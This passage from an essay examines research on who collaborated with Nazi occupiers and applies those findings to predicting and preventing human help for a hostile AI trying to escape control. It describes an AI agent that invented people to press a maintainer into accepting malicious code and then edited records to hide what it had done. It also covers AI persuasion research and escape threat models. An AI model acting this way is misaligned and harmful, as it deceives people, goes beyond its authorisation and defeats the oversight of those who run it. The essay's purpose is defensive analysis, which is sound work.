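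The economists replied that this mixing blurs the contrast between towns and so leads them to underestimate the true effect. That is correct if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration, but it also implies that the true effect was very large. Suppose every town had only 10 percent of its men in its own regiment and the rest were spread evenly over the army. The towns labelled as Pétain's would then have had only 10 percentage points more men under his command than other towns. If that gap raised collaboration by 7 percent, having all of a town's men under Pétain instead of none would raise it by about 70 percent.

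The mixing may have been less severe than this. The army called up the class of 1914 only after the fighting had begun, so older men who left with the local regiment in August may have stayed together more. A town might also have taken pride in its regiment no matter where its replacements came from.

Gelman adds that blurring weakens the signal relative to the noise, so an estimate that still reaches statistical significance is more likely to be exaggerated or to have the wrong sign. He also points out that the regiments' home districts form large blocks on the map. There are about 35,000 municipalities but only 158 recruiting offices, so the evidence is closer to 158 observations than to 35,000. The economists' margins of error account for the offices, but the blocks still make it easier for some unrelated regional difference to coincide with service under Pétain.

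Comparing towns on either side of a border between two regiments' districts partly deals with this. Within about 20 kilometres of such borders, the estimated effect is about 11 percent, with an interval from 1 to 21 percent. Population, deaths in the First World War and votes in 1914 show no clear jump at the border, but these checks are too imprecise to rule out substantial differences.

### Doubts about the list

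The historians' objections to the list are more serious. They say that it isn't in any public archive and that nobody knows who compiled it. Colonel Paul Paillole, the intelligence officer who had it, left his post at the end of 1944, although the economists say he supervised its collection in 1944 and 1945. The list names 9,403 members of the Parti Populaire Français, about a fifth of the party's 40,000 to 50,000 members, and very few economic collaborators.

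An incomplete list does not distort comparisons between towns if it is equally incomplete everywhere. But if it included 20 percent of collaborators in most towns and 21.4 percent in towns whose soldiers had served under Pétain, it would show 7 percent more collaborators in those towns even if the true rates were identical. One or two well-organised local intelligence offices might cause such a gap. More than half of the municipalities have nobody on the list, so small differences in coverage can matter a lot.

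The economists repeated the calculation with two other sources, a list of leading Vichy figures compiled by American intelligence and separate data on volunteers for the French anti-Bolshevik legion. The estimates were 6 to 7 percent, so the result is less likely to come from how the first list was compiled. They also excluded people living outside the municipality where they were born, since a man who had moved to a town in 1938 may have had no connection to its regiment in 1916. The estimates stayed between 6 and 9 percent.

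Gelman still wouldn't take the collaborator figures very seriously, and he cites the sociologist David Weakliem's view that the evidence is weak at best. The election results are safer because they don't depend on the list, though they do rely on matching towns to regiments. On average across the interwar elections, the right was about a fifth stronger and the centre weaker in towns whose regiments had served under Pétain, with no clear difference for the left. The economists have deposited their *Data and Code* (2023), so others can rerun the calculations, but they would need the original list to check the names.

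### What a hero's influence means for the theory of failure

If the effect is real, it's hard to explain by personal failure, because the army did not assign men to generals according to how well the men had done in life. Two equally successful shoemakers would have had different chances of being on the list because their towns' regiments had reached Verdun in different months. War damage is also an unlikely explanation, since the comparison is with men who fought in the same battle, and daily deaths were much the same just before and just after Pétain's promotion.

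The men under Pétain's command also received more medals, and the economists base their explanation on this. A veteran honoured at Verdun under Pétain shared in his reputation. If Pétain turned out to be a traitor, the veteran's own heroism would be worth less, so he had a reason to defend Pétain and follow him. Marcel Bucard and Joseph Darnand are the clearest examples. Pétain decorated both in the First World War, and they later entered the Legion of Honour. Both were strongly anti-German and fought well against Germany in 1939 and 1940, but then became leading collaborators.

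Bucard and Darnand's good position depended on Pétain, and they stood to lose it by opposing him. It therefore gave them a reason to collaborate, whereas the marginality thesis predicts that it would have kept them away. This won't apply everywhere, because few occupied countries had a national hero at the head of a collaborating government. Vichy also ran France's own administration, so following it did not feel like joining an invader, at least in 1940. Two famous leaders can't show how common such motives were among other collaborators.

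The effect extended to people who had not fought. The economists knew the age and sex of some of the people listed, so they could separate men who could have served in the line infantry from everyone else. Collaboration was higher in both groups in towns whose men had served at Verdun under Pétain. The idea of collaborating thus seems to have spread through personal contact, as in Larsen's model of how the Norwegian party grew.

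Even if the estimate is exactly right, it accounts for only 7 of every 107 listed collaborators in the towns concerned. Any number of the other 100 could have been failures. *Heroes and Villains* is good evidence that something other than failure mattered, but its data can't be used to measure how much failure mattered.

### Clubs and the lonely recruit

Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth also counted members by town, but in Germany, and they tested isolation more directly. The American journalist William Shirer had described marginal loners as the core of Hitler's support. If he was right, the Nazi Party should have grown faster in towns with few clubs.

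*Bowling for Fascism* uses city directories from the 1920s, requested from hundreds of German towns. Directories survived for 229 towns and listed 22,127 associations, not counting political and religious ones. The paper takes its party members from an existing random sample of 38,752 membership cards and matches them to the towns by place of residence and party region, because place names alone can be ambiguous. This gave 9,169 people who had joined between 1925 and January 1933.

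In towns with an above-average density of clubs, about 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined in those years, compared with about 28 in other towns. Where density was one standard deviation higher, people joined at least 15 percent faster. The figure of a third, which is still cited, comes from an earlier version of the study. The pattern held for both military and civilian clubs, and for clubs that mixed social classes as well as those that didn't.

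Towns with many clubs could have differed in other ways that helped the Nazis, so the researchers allowed for town size and the shares of Catholics and workers, all of which affected both clubs and party growth. They also used the density of clubs in the 1860s to predict the density in the 1920s, and found that people still joined the party faster where the predicted density was higher. Many of the early clubs had ties to the democratic revolution of 1848, so people are unlikely to have founded them out of sympathy for anything like Nazism. But towns with a long tradition of clubs may have differed in other lasting ways, such as having a stronger middle class.

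The town figures do not rule out that it was the lonely people in sociable towns who joined. *Bowling for Fascism* cites research on individuals that makes this less likely. In Marburg, Rudy Koshar found that new party members belonged to more clubs on average than people who did not join. One new member, a salesman called Emil Wissner, had been in gymnastics clubs since 1904 and used them to recruit. Helmut Anheier studied members who had joined in places without a local branch. Those with at least four connections to associations were 18 times as likely to found a branch as those with none. Founders are bound to be more sociable than ordinary members, so Koshar's comparison is more useful here.

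The result may not carry over to occupied countries. A German choir whose members admired a local Nazi could bring in recruits, while a Norwegian choir in 1942 was more likely to exclude anyone who joined the NS. Even within Germany, the effect of social ties seems to have depended on the setting, since places with more clubs did not have faster Nazi Party entry in states with more stable governments. The German results refute the idea that fascist movements need lonely people, but they don't show that few NSB or NS members were lonely.

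### Lists of suspects

Linking individuals to other records would answer the question better, and the Netherlands now has a list to start from. In January 2025 the index to the CABR's case files went online, with the names of about 425,000 people. The Dutch National Archives had also planned to put scans of the files online, but held them back after the Dutch privacy authority warned that this would break privacy law. The index gives a name, a date and place of birth, and the number of the file to request. It doesn't show what the person was accused of or whether a court convicted them.

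Linking records requires each person's name, date of birth and place of birth. But the public can only search the index for particular people, so it is of little use for comparing 425,000 people with their neighbours. A researcher would need a copy of the whole index, permission to use it, and information from the files on what each person was alleged to have done.

Without that information, the index is a poor list of collaborators, let alone collaborationists. It has more than four times as many names as the NSB had members at its peak. The courts and tribunals convicted at most about 15 percent of these people, and some of the others had done nothing.

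Norway's list of 92,000 suspects is closer than the Dutch one to a list of collaborators, since well over half had belonged to the Nasjonal Samling (NS). If a historian linked both countries' suspects to prewar tax rolls and found the Norwegians poorer, that would not show that Norwegian collaborators were poorer than Dutch ones, because the Dutch average would include many more innocent people.

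### How links go wrong

Linking records can produce false matches, which join the records of two different people, and missed matches, which leave out someone who is in both sources. Suppose that 2,000 Dutchmen share the same first name and surname, and that their births are spread evenly over 50 years. About 40 of them were born in each year, so a name and birth year are almost useless for telling them apart. Even with the full date of birth, about one in ten still matches somebody else. Adding the place of birth removes most of these cases, unless the clerk wrote down where the man lived instead.

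False matches usually make collaborators look more average, because the wrong man is more or less a random man with the same name. One false match barely affects statistics on 400,000 people, but in a public index it can ruin a man's reputation by wrongly making him a suspect.

Missed matches can cause a larger error in tests of the marginality thesis because drifters are harder to trace. A married baker who lives at the same address for 20 years appears in every register. A labourer who moves between lodgings, gives the wrong age and works for a year in Germany may appear in only one. If 20 percent of collaborators lived like the labourer, and a researcher could trace half of them but 90 percent of the others, drifters would make up only 12 percent of the linked sample, and collaborators would look more settled than they were. Women who married between the two records are also hard to trace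 because their surnames often changed.

Researchers can correct for this by tracing the comparison group in the same way. If they look for everyone in a town's 1939 population register in the same tax and marriage records, they will miss drifters among the neighbours as well as among the collaborators. Comparing linked collaborators with published census totals would be a mistake, because the census includes the people whom linkage tends to lose.

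### What a linked study could settle

The best design would start with the population rather than the list. A researcher could record the income, occupation, household and earlier convictions of all adults living in a few dozen Dutch municipalities just before the invasion, then see who later appears in the index. The files would show which of them had joined the NSB or volunteered for the SS. This would provide a local baseline, which hardly any study of collaborators has had.

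If a town of 50,000 people were typical of the country, about 2,400 of them would be in the index. Thirty such towns would provide more than 70,000 people, enough to examine party members, soldiers and informers separately. Economists have shown that work on this scale is practical by digitising the Nazi Party's membership cards.

Comparing brothers of whom only one joined would be even better, because they had the same father, usually the same church and often much the same schooling. If the brothers who joined had lost jobs or failed exams before 1940 more often than those who did not, that would be strong evidence that collaborators were déclassés. If both groups had done equally well, family politics or the people they met would be a more promising explanation. But brothers often joined together, and the comparison would leave out these pairs, so it would reveal little about families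 in which collaboration was normal.

Linked records could thus settle most of the argument about poverty, downward mobility and crime, at least for people who were reported after the war. They are much less useful for measuring social isolation. A register shows whether a man was married and how many people lived in his house, but an unmarried lodger may still have had many friends. To learn about friendships, researchers would still have to read the letters in the files, which is slow because privacy rules confine the work to a reading room in The Hague.

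## Predicting who would knowingly serve a hostile AI

Even if marginal people did join collaborationist parties more often than others, listing them would be a bad way to find future collaborators. Suppose that 2 percent of the 100,000 adults in a district will join such a party, about the share of Norwegian adults who belonged to the NS at its peak. Suppose also that 10 percent of the adults are marginal and that their representation ratio is 2. Then 400 of the 10,000 marginal adults will join, along with 1,600 other people. If every marginal adult were listed as a likely recruit, 96 percent of the people on the list would not join, and 80 percent of the actual recruits would be missing from it.

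Other ratios give these results:

| Representation ratio | Marginal people who join | Names on the list that are wrong | Recruits the list misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 98% | 90% |
| 2 | 400 | 96% | 80% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 80% | 0% |

The share of correct names equals the ratio times the base rate, which is the share of the population that joins. In this district the ratio can't go above 10, because at 10 every recruit is marginal. Even then, four out of five names on the list would be wrong, because the district has five times as many marginal people as recruits.

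Several traits together might predict recruits better than one. A test that caught 80 percent of future recruits and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of everyone else would be far better than anything the studies of collaborators could support. If 2,000 of the 100,000 adults were going to join, it would flag 1,600 of them and 4,900 other people, so about one in four of those flagged would be a recruit. If only 10 were going to join, it would flag 8 of them and about 5,000 others, so only one in 626 would be a recruit.

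Nobody knows how many people would knowingly help an AI that was trying to escape human control. As long as the AI had no visible power and little to offer, the number would probably be closer to 10 in 100,000 than to 2,000 in 100,000.

### American spies

Spying resembles this kind of help more closely than party membership does, because spies act in secret and need access to something valuable. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, describes 209 Americans who committed or attempted espionage or related offences, and groups them by when they began. Her figures come from a Defense Department research centre.

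| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of spies | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Under 30 when they began | 38% | 55% | 16% |
| 40 or over when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Married when they began | 70% | 51% | 57% |
| At least 16 years of education | 39% | 37% | 60% |

The percentages for marriage and education leave out people with missing information. Information on education is missing for 27 of the 67 most recent spies.

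The profile of new spies changed a great deal within one generation. In the 1980s, many young servicemen with only a high-school education tried to sell secrets, often without success. In the 1990s, the typical new spy was a middle-aged civilian, so a security officer who had learned from the earlier cases to look for young servicemen would have been watching the wrong people. Herbig considers 209 people too few for any analysis more sophisticated than comparing percentages, so nobody could have built a reliable test from these cases.

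The spies after 1990 don't look like misfits. But their education and age partly reflect who gets jobs with access to secrets, so they should be compared with other people in those jobs. Herbig gives a rough baseline only for sex. Men were 91 percent of the spies, about 1.8 times their share of the general population. She also reports that four times as many men as women worked in government and military jobs with access to secrets. If men therefore held 80 percent of those jobs, their share of the spies was only 1.1 times their share of the jobs, and most of their overrepresentation among the spies reflects who had the opportunity to spy.

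Money was the most common motive after 1990, but it played a part for only 28 percent of the spies, and 68 percent received no payment. Divided loyalties, like those of the German minority in Denmark, came second at 22 percent, followed by disgruntlement and the wish to please someone. Disgruntlement is the closest of these to the marginality thesis, but someone can resent an employer and still have a good salary and plenty of friends.

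Like the trial files, Herbig's database has a selection problem, because it includes only spies whose cases became public. A careful spy with a steady marriage and no unexplained money is harder to catch than one who drinks and buys a sports car, so undetected spies may well be more settled than those in the table.

The base rate is hard to establish for the same reason, but it must be very low. About four million Americans held security clearances in 2015. If as many as 400 of them had been spies, or one in 10,000, the imaginary test above would have flagged 320 spies and about 200,000 loyal people.

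According to Herbig, a person commits espionage only if they have an opportunity, the idea of using it and a motive, and if neither their own scruples nor the controls around them stop them. An employer can learn only a little about motives and scruples, but it decides how many people can open a file and whether anyone checks the log.

### What carries over from occupied Europe

A hostile AI would probably need several kinds of help, and each would attract different people. Among Nazi collaborators in Denmark, informers were far more likely than auxiliary policemen to have earlier convictions. An AI might want an engineer to copy its software to an outside computer, someone to rent a flat or collect a parcel, and someone to argue in public that people should leave it alone. The errands might suit a person who needed money and asked no questions, but the engineer would have to hold a job that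 very few marginal people get, so a single profile of the AI collaborator would be wrong about at least one of these roles.

Personal contacts should matter too, as they did when members brought colleagues and relatives into the Nazi parties. Herbig reports that among recent American spies who were recruited, 40 percent were recruited by family or friends. An AI's first helper could introduce it to the second. Existing political sympathies probably matter as well, as they did in Amsterdam. If the French finding about Pétain's regiments is right, knowing whom people already admire and trust would also help.

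The most important difference is that everyone in occupied Europe could see German power, and for a while it looked likely to last. In Norway, almost all the wartime party members joined after the invasion. An AI still hiding from its developers could offer no such evidence that it would win, so people who only wanted to be on the winning side would have no reason to help it. If it openly gained control of something important, many more people might work with it out of fear, ambition or a wish to keep hospitals running. The evidence from the 1940s would apply much better then, but predicting individual collaborators would be less useful.

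Secrecy also weakens the reasoning behind the marginality thesis. Most NSB members were open about their politics, so their neighbours knew whom to shun. An engineer who secretly gave an AI a password would lose his friends only if somebody found out. He would still have more to lose than an unemployed man, so the thesis doesn't fail completely, but the deterrent would depend on his chance of getting caught.

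The AI might also choose its helpers, whereas a party mostly took the people who came forward. Waffen-SS recruiters did turn applicants away, but they couldn't talk privately with every engineer in a company. An AI might, and it could offer one person money, another companionship and a third a moral argument. Its helpers would then share whatever traits the AI had looked for. If it approached only people who worked in data centres, a historian who compared its helpers with the general population would find them unusually well paid.

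Finally, the AI might need very few people, whereas Germany wanted tens of thousands of volunteers. If 1,000 people each had the access an AI needs and a one in 1,000 chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one would agree would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Even very successful screening that halved the risk from each person would leave a 39 percent chance. Studies of averages can show whether a group is more or less likely to contain willing helpers, but they are much less useful when one helper is enough.

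### People who would welcome replacement

Some people say publicly that they would accept or welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. The journalist Sigal Samuel calls them AI successionists. They see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it is wrong to hold AI back or even to align it with human values. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes this definition and objects that it leaves out a larger group in Silicon Valley. These people also expect posthumans to replace our species, but they want to become the posthumans themselves, with the help of an AI that does what they ask. They would have little reason to help an AI that didn't do what they asked.

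The best-known holders of such views are very successful. Richard Sutton, who in 2025 received the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, has called succession to AI inevitable and said that people should not resist it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In a press essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children, whom no parent would want to control with an off switch. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that at a 2015 party Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

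Elon Musk wrote on 5 October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. However, a one-line post is weak evidence of what Musk would want in practice.

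These examples refute the idea that only failures find replacement attractive. They can't show what most successionists are like, because journalists quote famous people, not an unemployed man who posts the same opinion under a false name. This is another sample that over-represents well-placed people.

Approving of AI succession also doesn't mean that someone would help a hostile AI. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants a "worthy successor" to humanity, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him when noting that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. They might consider an AI that lied and attacked people unworthy. Occupied Norway had tens of thousands of party members but far fewer volunteers for the front. Going from approving of AI succession to committing a crime for it is probably at least as large a step as going from party membership to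 the front.

People who work on AI are a more relevant group, because some of them have the access that an AI would need. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that humanity would end up ruled by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative and feared extinction more. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, writes that many people there see handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. The employee also sounded resigned, and resignation may lead people to do nothing rather than help.

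*The Memetics of AI Successionism* traces support for replacing humanity with AI to distress rather than personal failure. People who follow AI closely find its progress and risks painful to think about. An ideology that presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves this distress, so it should spread. If this is right, the people most exposed to such ideas are those who think about AI all day, including many who build it. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since distress could equally well lead someone to campaign against AI or change careers.

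Different motives for wanting humanity gone would also attract different people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which more people wish for human extinction. Some want justice for genocide or environmental harm, some want to end suffering, some like the idea of a fresh start with AI, and some enjoy feeling powerful. The last motive might fit the kind of resentful failure associated with collaboration in the 1940s. The first two could appeal to unusually conscientious people with friends, families and steady jobs. The scenario is not evidence of how common any of these motives is.

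### Surveys and attachment

General surveys suggest that openly serving a hostile AI would be unpopular. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, two thirds of adults thought that advanced AI was likely to significantly harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

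If an AI's helpers had to act in public, most could expect their neighbours to disapprove, as NS members could. But the opinions that matter are those of a helper's own circle, and the German minority in South Jutland approved of serving Germany. If Teslo's impression is right, a few offices in San Francisco could be similar, with well-placed people holding views that most Americans would find shocking.

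None of these questions covers whether people would welcome replacement or help bring it about. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on the moral status of AI, comes slightly closer. It asked 765 members of the public whether society should protect the welfare of various groups. For AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can feel things, about 43 percent agreed and 32 percent disagreed. Agreement was 22 percent for AI without such experience and 96 percent for humans.

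Wanting to protect a machine that can feel from cruelty is very different from wanting it to rule, just as many people want to protect animals without wanting to be governed by them. The view is also far too common to be a useful warning sign. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help a hostile AI, and every one of them held this view, 4,299 of every 4,300 people who held it would still not help.

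Attachment to a particular AI system might be a stronger motive than an opinion about AI in general. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published his conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, because he believed it was sentient, and Google fired him. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days after many people complained, some writing that they had lost a friend. Lemoine's case shows that someone with a good job may break his employer's rules for an AI's sake, but he had no reason to think LaMDA was hostile, and the GPT-4o users only wrote complaints. We can't tell from either case how many attached users would keep helping an AI once they knew it meant to harm people.

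Loneliness might matter here, though it apparently didn't for parties that recruited through friends and relatives. An AI doesn't need a mutual acquaintance to reach someone, and a person with nobody else to talk to may talk to it for hours. This is a reasonable argument for expecting lonely people to be over-represented among an AI's helpers, but there is no evidence for it yet.

### How persuasive AI is

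*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether an AI could talk people into things. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

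The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

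The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI limited to messages of human length and speed did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader gave them false information.

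This is bad news for anyone hoping to protect people by watching those on the margins of society. The AI's lead over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, and was only somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more). The researchers had mainly told the AI to supply information, so it evidently didn't need to find each person's weak spot to persuade a wide range of people. An AI that tailored its appeal to each person might or might not do better.

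On the other hand, nobody in these experiments risked anything by changing their mind about a British policy, and the most anyone could give away was a pound they had just received. Someone who helped a hostile AI could lose their career and freedom, and would have to overcome a moral objection far stronger than most people's views on policy. The participants were also volunteers in paid online studies, talking to strangers.

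The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to persuade someone permanently. But an AI could talk to the same person every day, and if it needs a helper to approve just one request, he has to stay persuaded only until then.

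### Deceived helpers

An AI may not need to convert anyone if it can hide what it is or what it wants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw an attempt at this while testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

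In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a freely available program. It researched the program's maintainers, the volunteers or employees who decide which changes to accept, then invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files to other people, and one member of the public who suspected a trick opened the code in an isolated environment.

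AISI had given the agents open access to the internet, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent was also trying to complete the task AISI had set, so the incident is better evidence of what an AI can do than of what a hostile AI would want.

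If the maintainer had approved the code, he would have helped the AI without being a collaborator, because he would have believed he was accepting a useful change from other programmers. A Norwegian who joined the NS in 1942 knew whose side he was joining, and the marginality thesis is meant to explain that kind of knowing choice. A grudge against society or a belief in AI succession can explain why someone knowingly betrays other people, but a busy programmer can believe a plausible lie without having either.

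The people at risk of being deceived are therefore different from those who would knowingly help. The agent chose the maintainer because he could approve the code. Whether a man in his position is deceived probably depends on how much time he has and how he checks requests from strangers. Being well liked and eager to help might even make him more vulnerable. An employer could learn very little about that risk from a prison record or a divorce.

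Some cases fall in between. Someone may know he's dealing with an AI but believe its false account of its goals, or may take money and avoid asking what the job is for. The Danish judges often had only a volunteer's word, but investigators of an AI incident might have the messages between the AI and its helper. Those would show what he was told, though not always what he believed.

### Watching people or limiting access

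The reasons for paying attention to marginal people are strongest for particular roles, as the Danish informers suggest. If an AI mainly needed people to run illegal errands for cash, criminals and people in debt would be obvious candidates. Lonely people may also spend more time with AI systems. A ratio of 5 isn't impossible for some combination of role and trait, and would mean half of the helpers came from a tenth of the population.

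Whether one correct name in ten is good enough depends on what happens to the other nine. Offering ten people debt advice or companionship to reach the one who would later help a hostile AI would be a good use of money, and the other nine would benefit too, but dismissing or spying on all ten would be unjust. With a base rate of one in 10,000 and the same ratio, only one name in 2,000 would be right. An employer could then justify little except help that was worth offering anyway.

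Harsh treatment could also create the danger it was meant to prevent. The Amsterdam factory worker whose colleagues threatened him eventually betrayed them to the Germans. Disgruntlement was also one of the more common motives among recent American spies. An employee who learned that his company distrusted him because he was divorced and lived alone would have a new reason to resent it.

An AI could also get around the screening. In the first example, with a ratio of 2, it would have to approach 25 marginal people on average to find one who was willing, compared with 56 among everyone else. If it knew that security staff were watching only the marginal people, it could approach the others instead. That would take about twice as many conversations, which would be very little extra effort for an AI. People with sensitive access have usually passed checks on their education, work history and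 criminal record, so few of them would be marginal anyway.

A person's existing beliefs probably predict better than poverty whether he would knowingly help a hostile AI, but screening for them is difficult because anyone who wanted to keep his job could hide his opinions. Suppose that one in 1,000 employees would help a hostile AI and that successionists were 20 times as likely as the average employee to do so. If a company dismissed every successionist, 98 percent of the people it dismissed would not have helped. The dismissals would also teach the remaining employees to keep quiet, including those who might have warned the company about a colleague.

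A company that limits what any one person can do doesn't need to predict who will betray the others. In the earlier example, 1,000 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of helping a hostile AI. If any of them could act alone, the chance of finding at least one helper was 63 percent. If the company divides them into 500 fixed pairs and requires both members of a pair to approve every dangerous action, the chance that both members of at least one pair are willing is about one in 2,000.

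That calculation assumes that the two members of a pair decide independently, but friends and colleagues recruit each other. If a willing person's partner had a one in ten chance of also being willing, the overall risk would be about 5 percent. If any two employees could approve an action together, the AI would need only two willing people among all 1,000, and the chance of finding them would be 26 percent. An AI that talked to everyone could introduce them to each other. The person who asks for approval should therefore not be able to choose who gives it.

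Such rules slow down ordinary work, and people in a hurry find ways around them. They also don't stop two people from believing the same lie. But unlike background checks, they give some protection against deceived helpers as well as knowing ones, because a second maintainer reading the same code may notice that something is wrong.

Making suspicious approaches easy to report would help catch a hostile AI that has to approach many people to find a helper. If it had to approach 56 people to find one, and each of the 55 who refused had a one in ten chance of reporting it, the probability that nobody reported it would be about 0.3 percent. But people have to recognise what is happening before they can report it, and an AI could sound them out slowly or pretend to be someone else. In the AISI case, a person publicly challenged the agent's request, but AISI's staff first learned that something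 was wrong from an alert about unusual network traffic.
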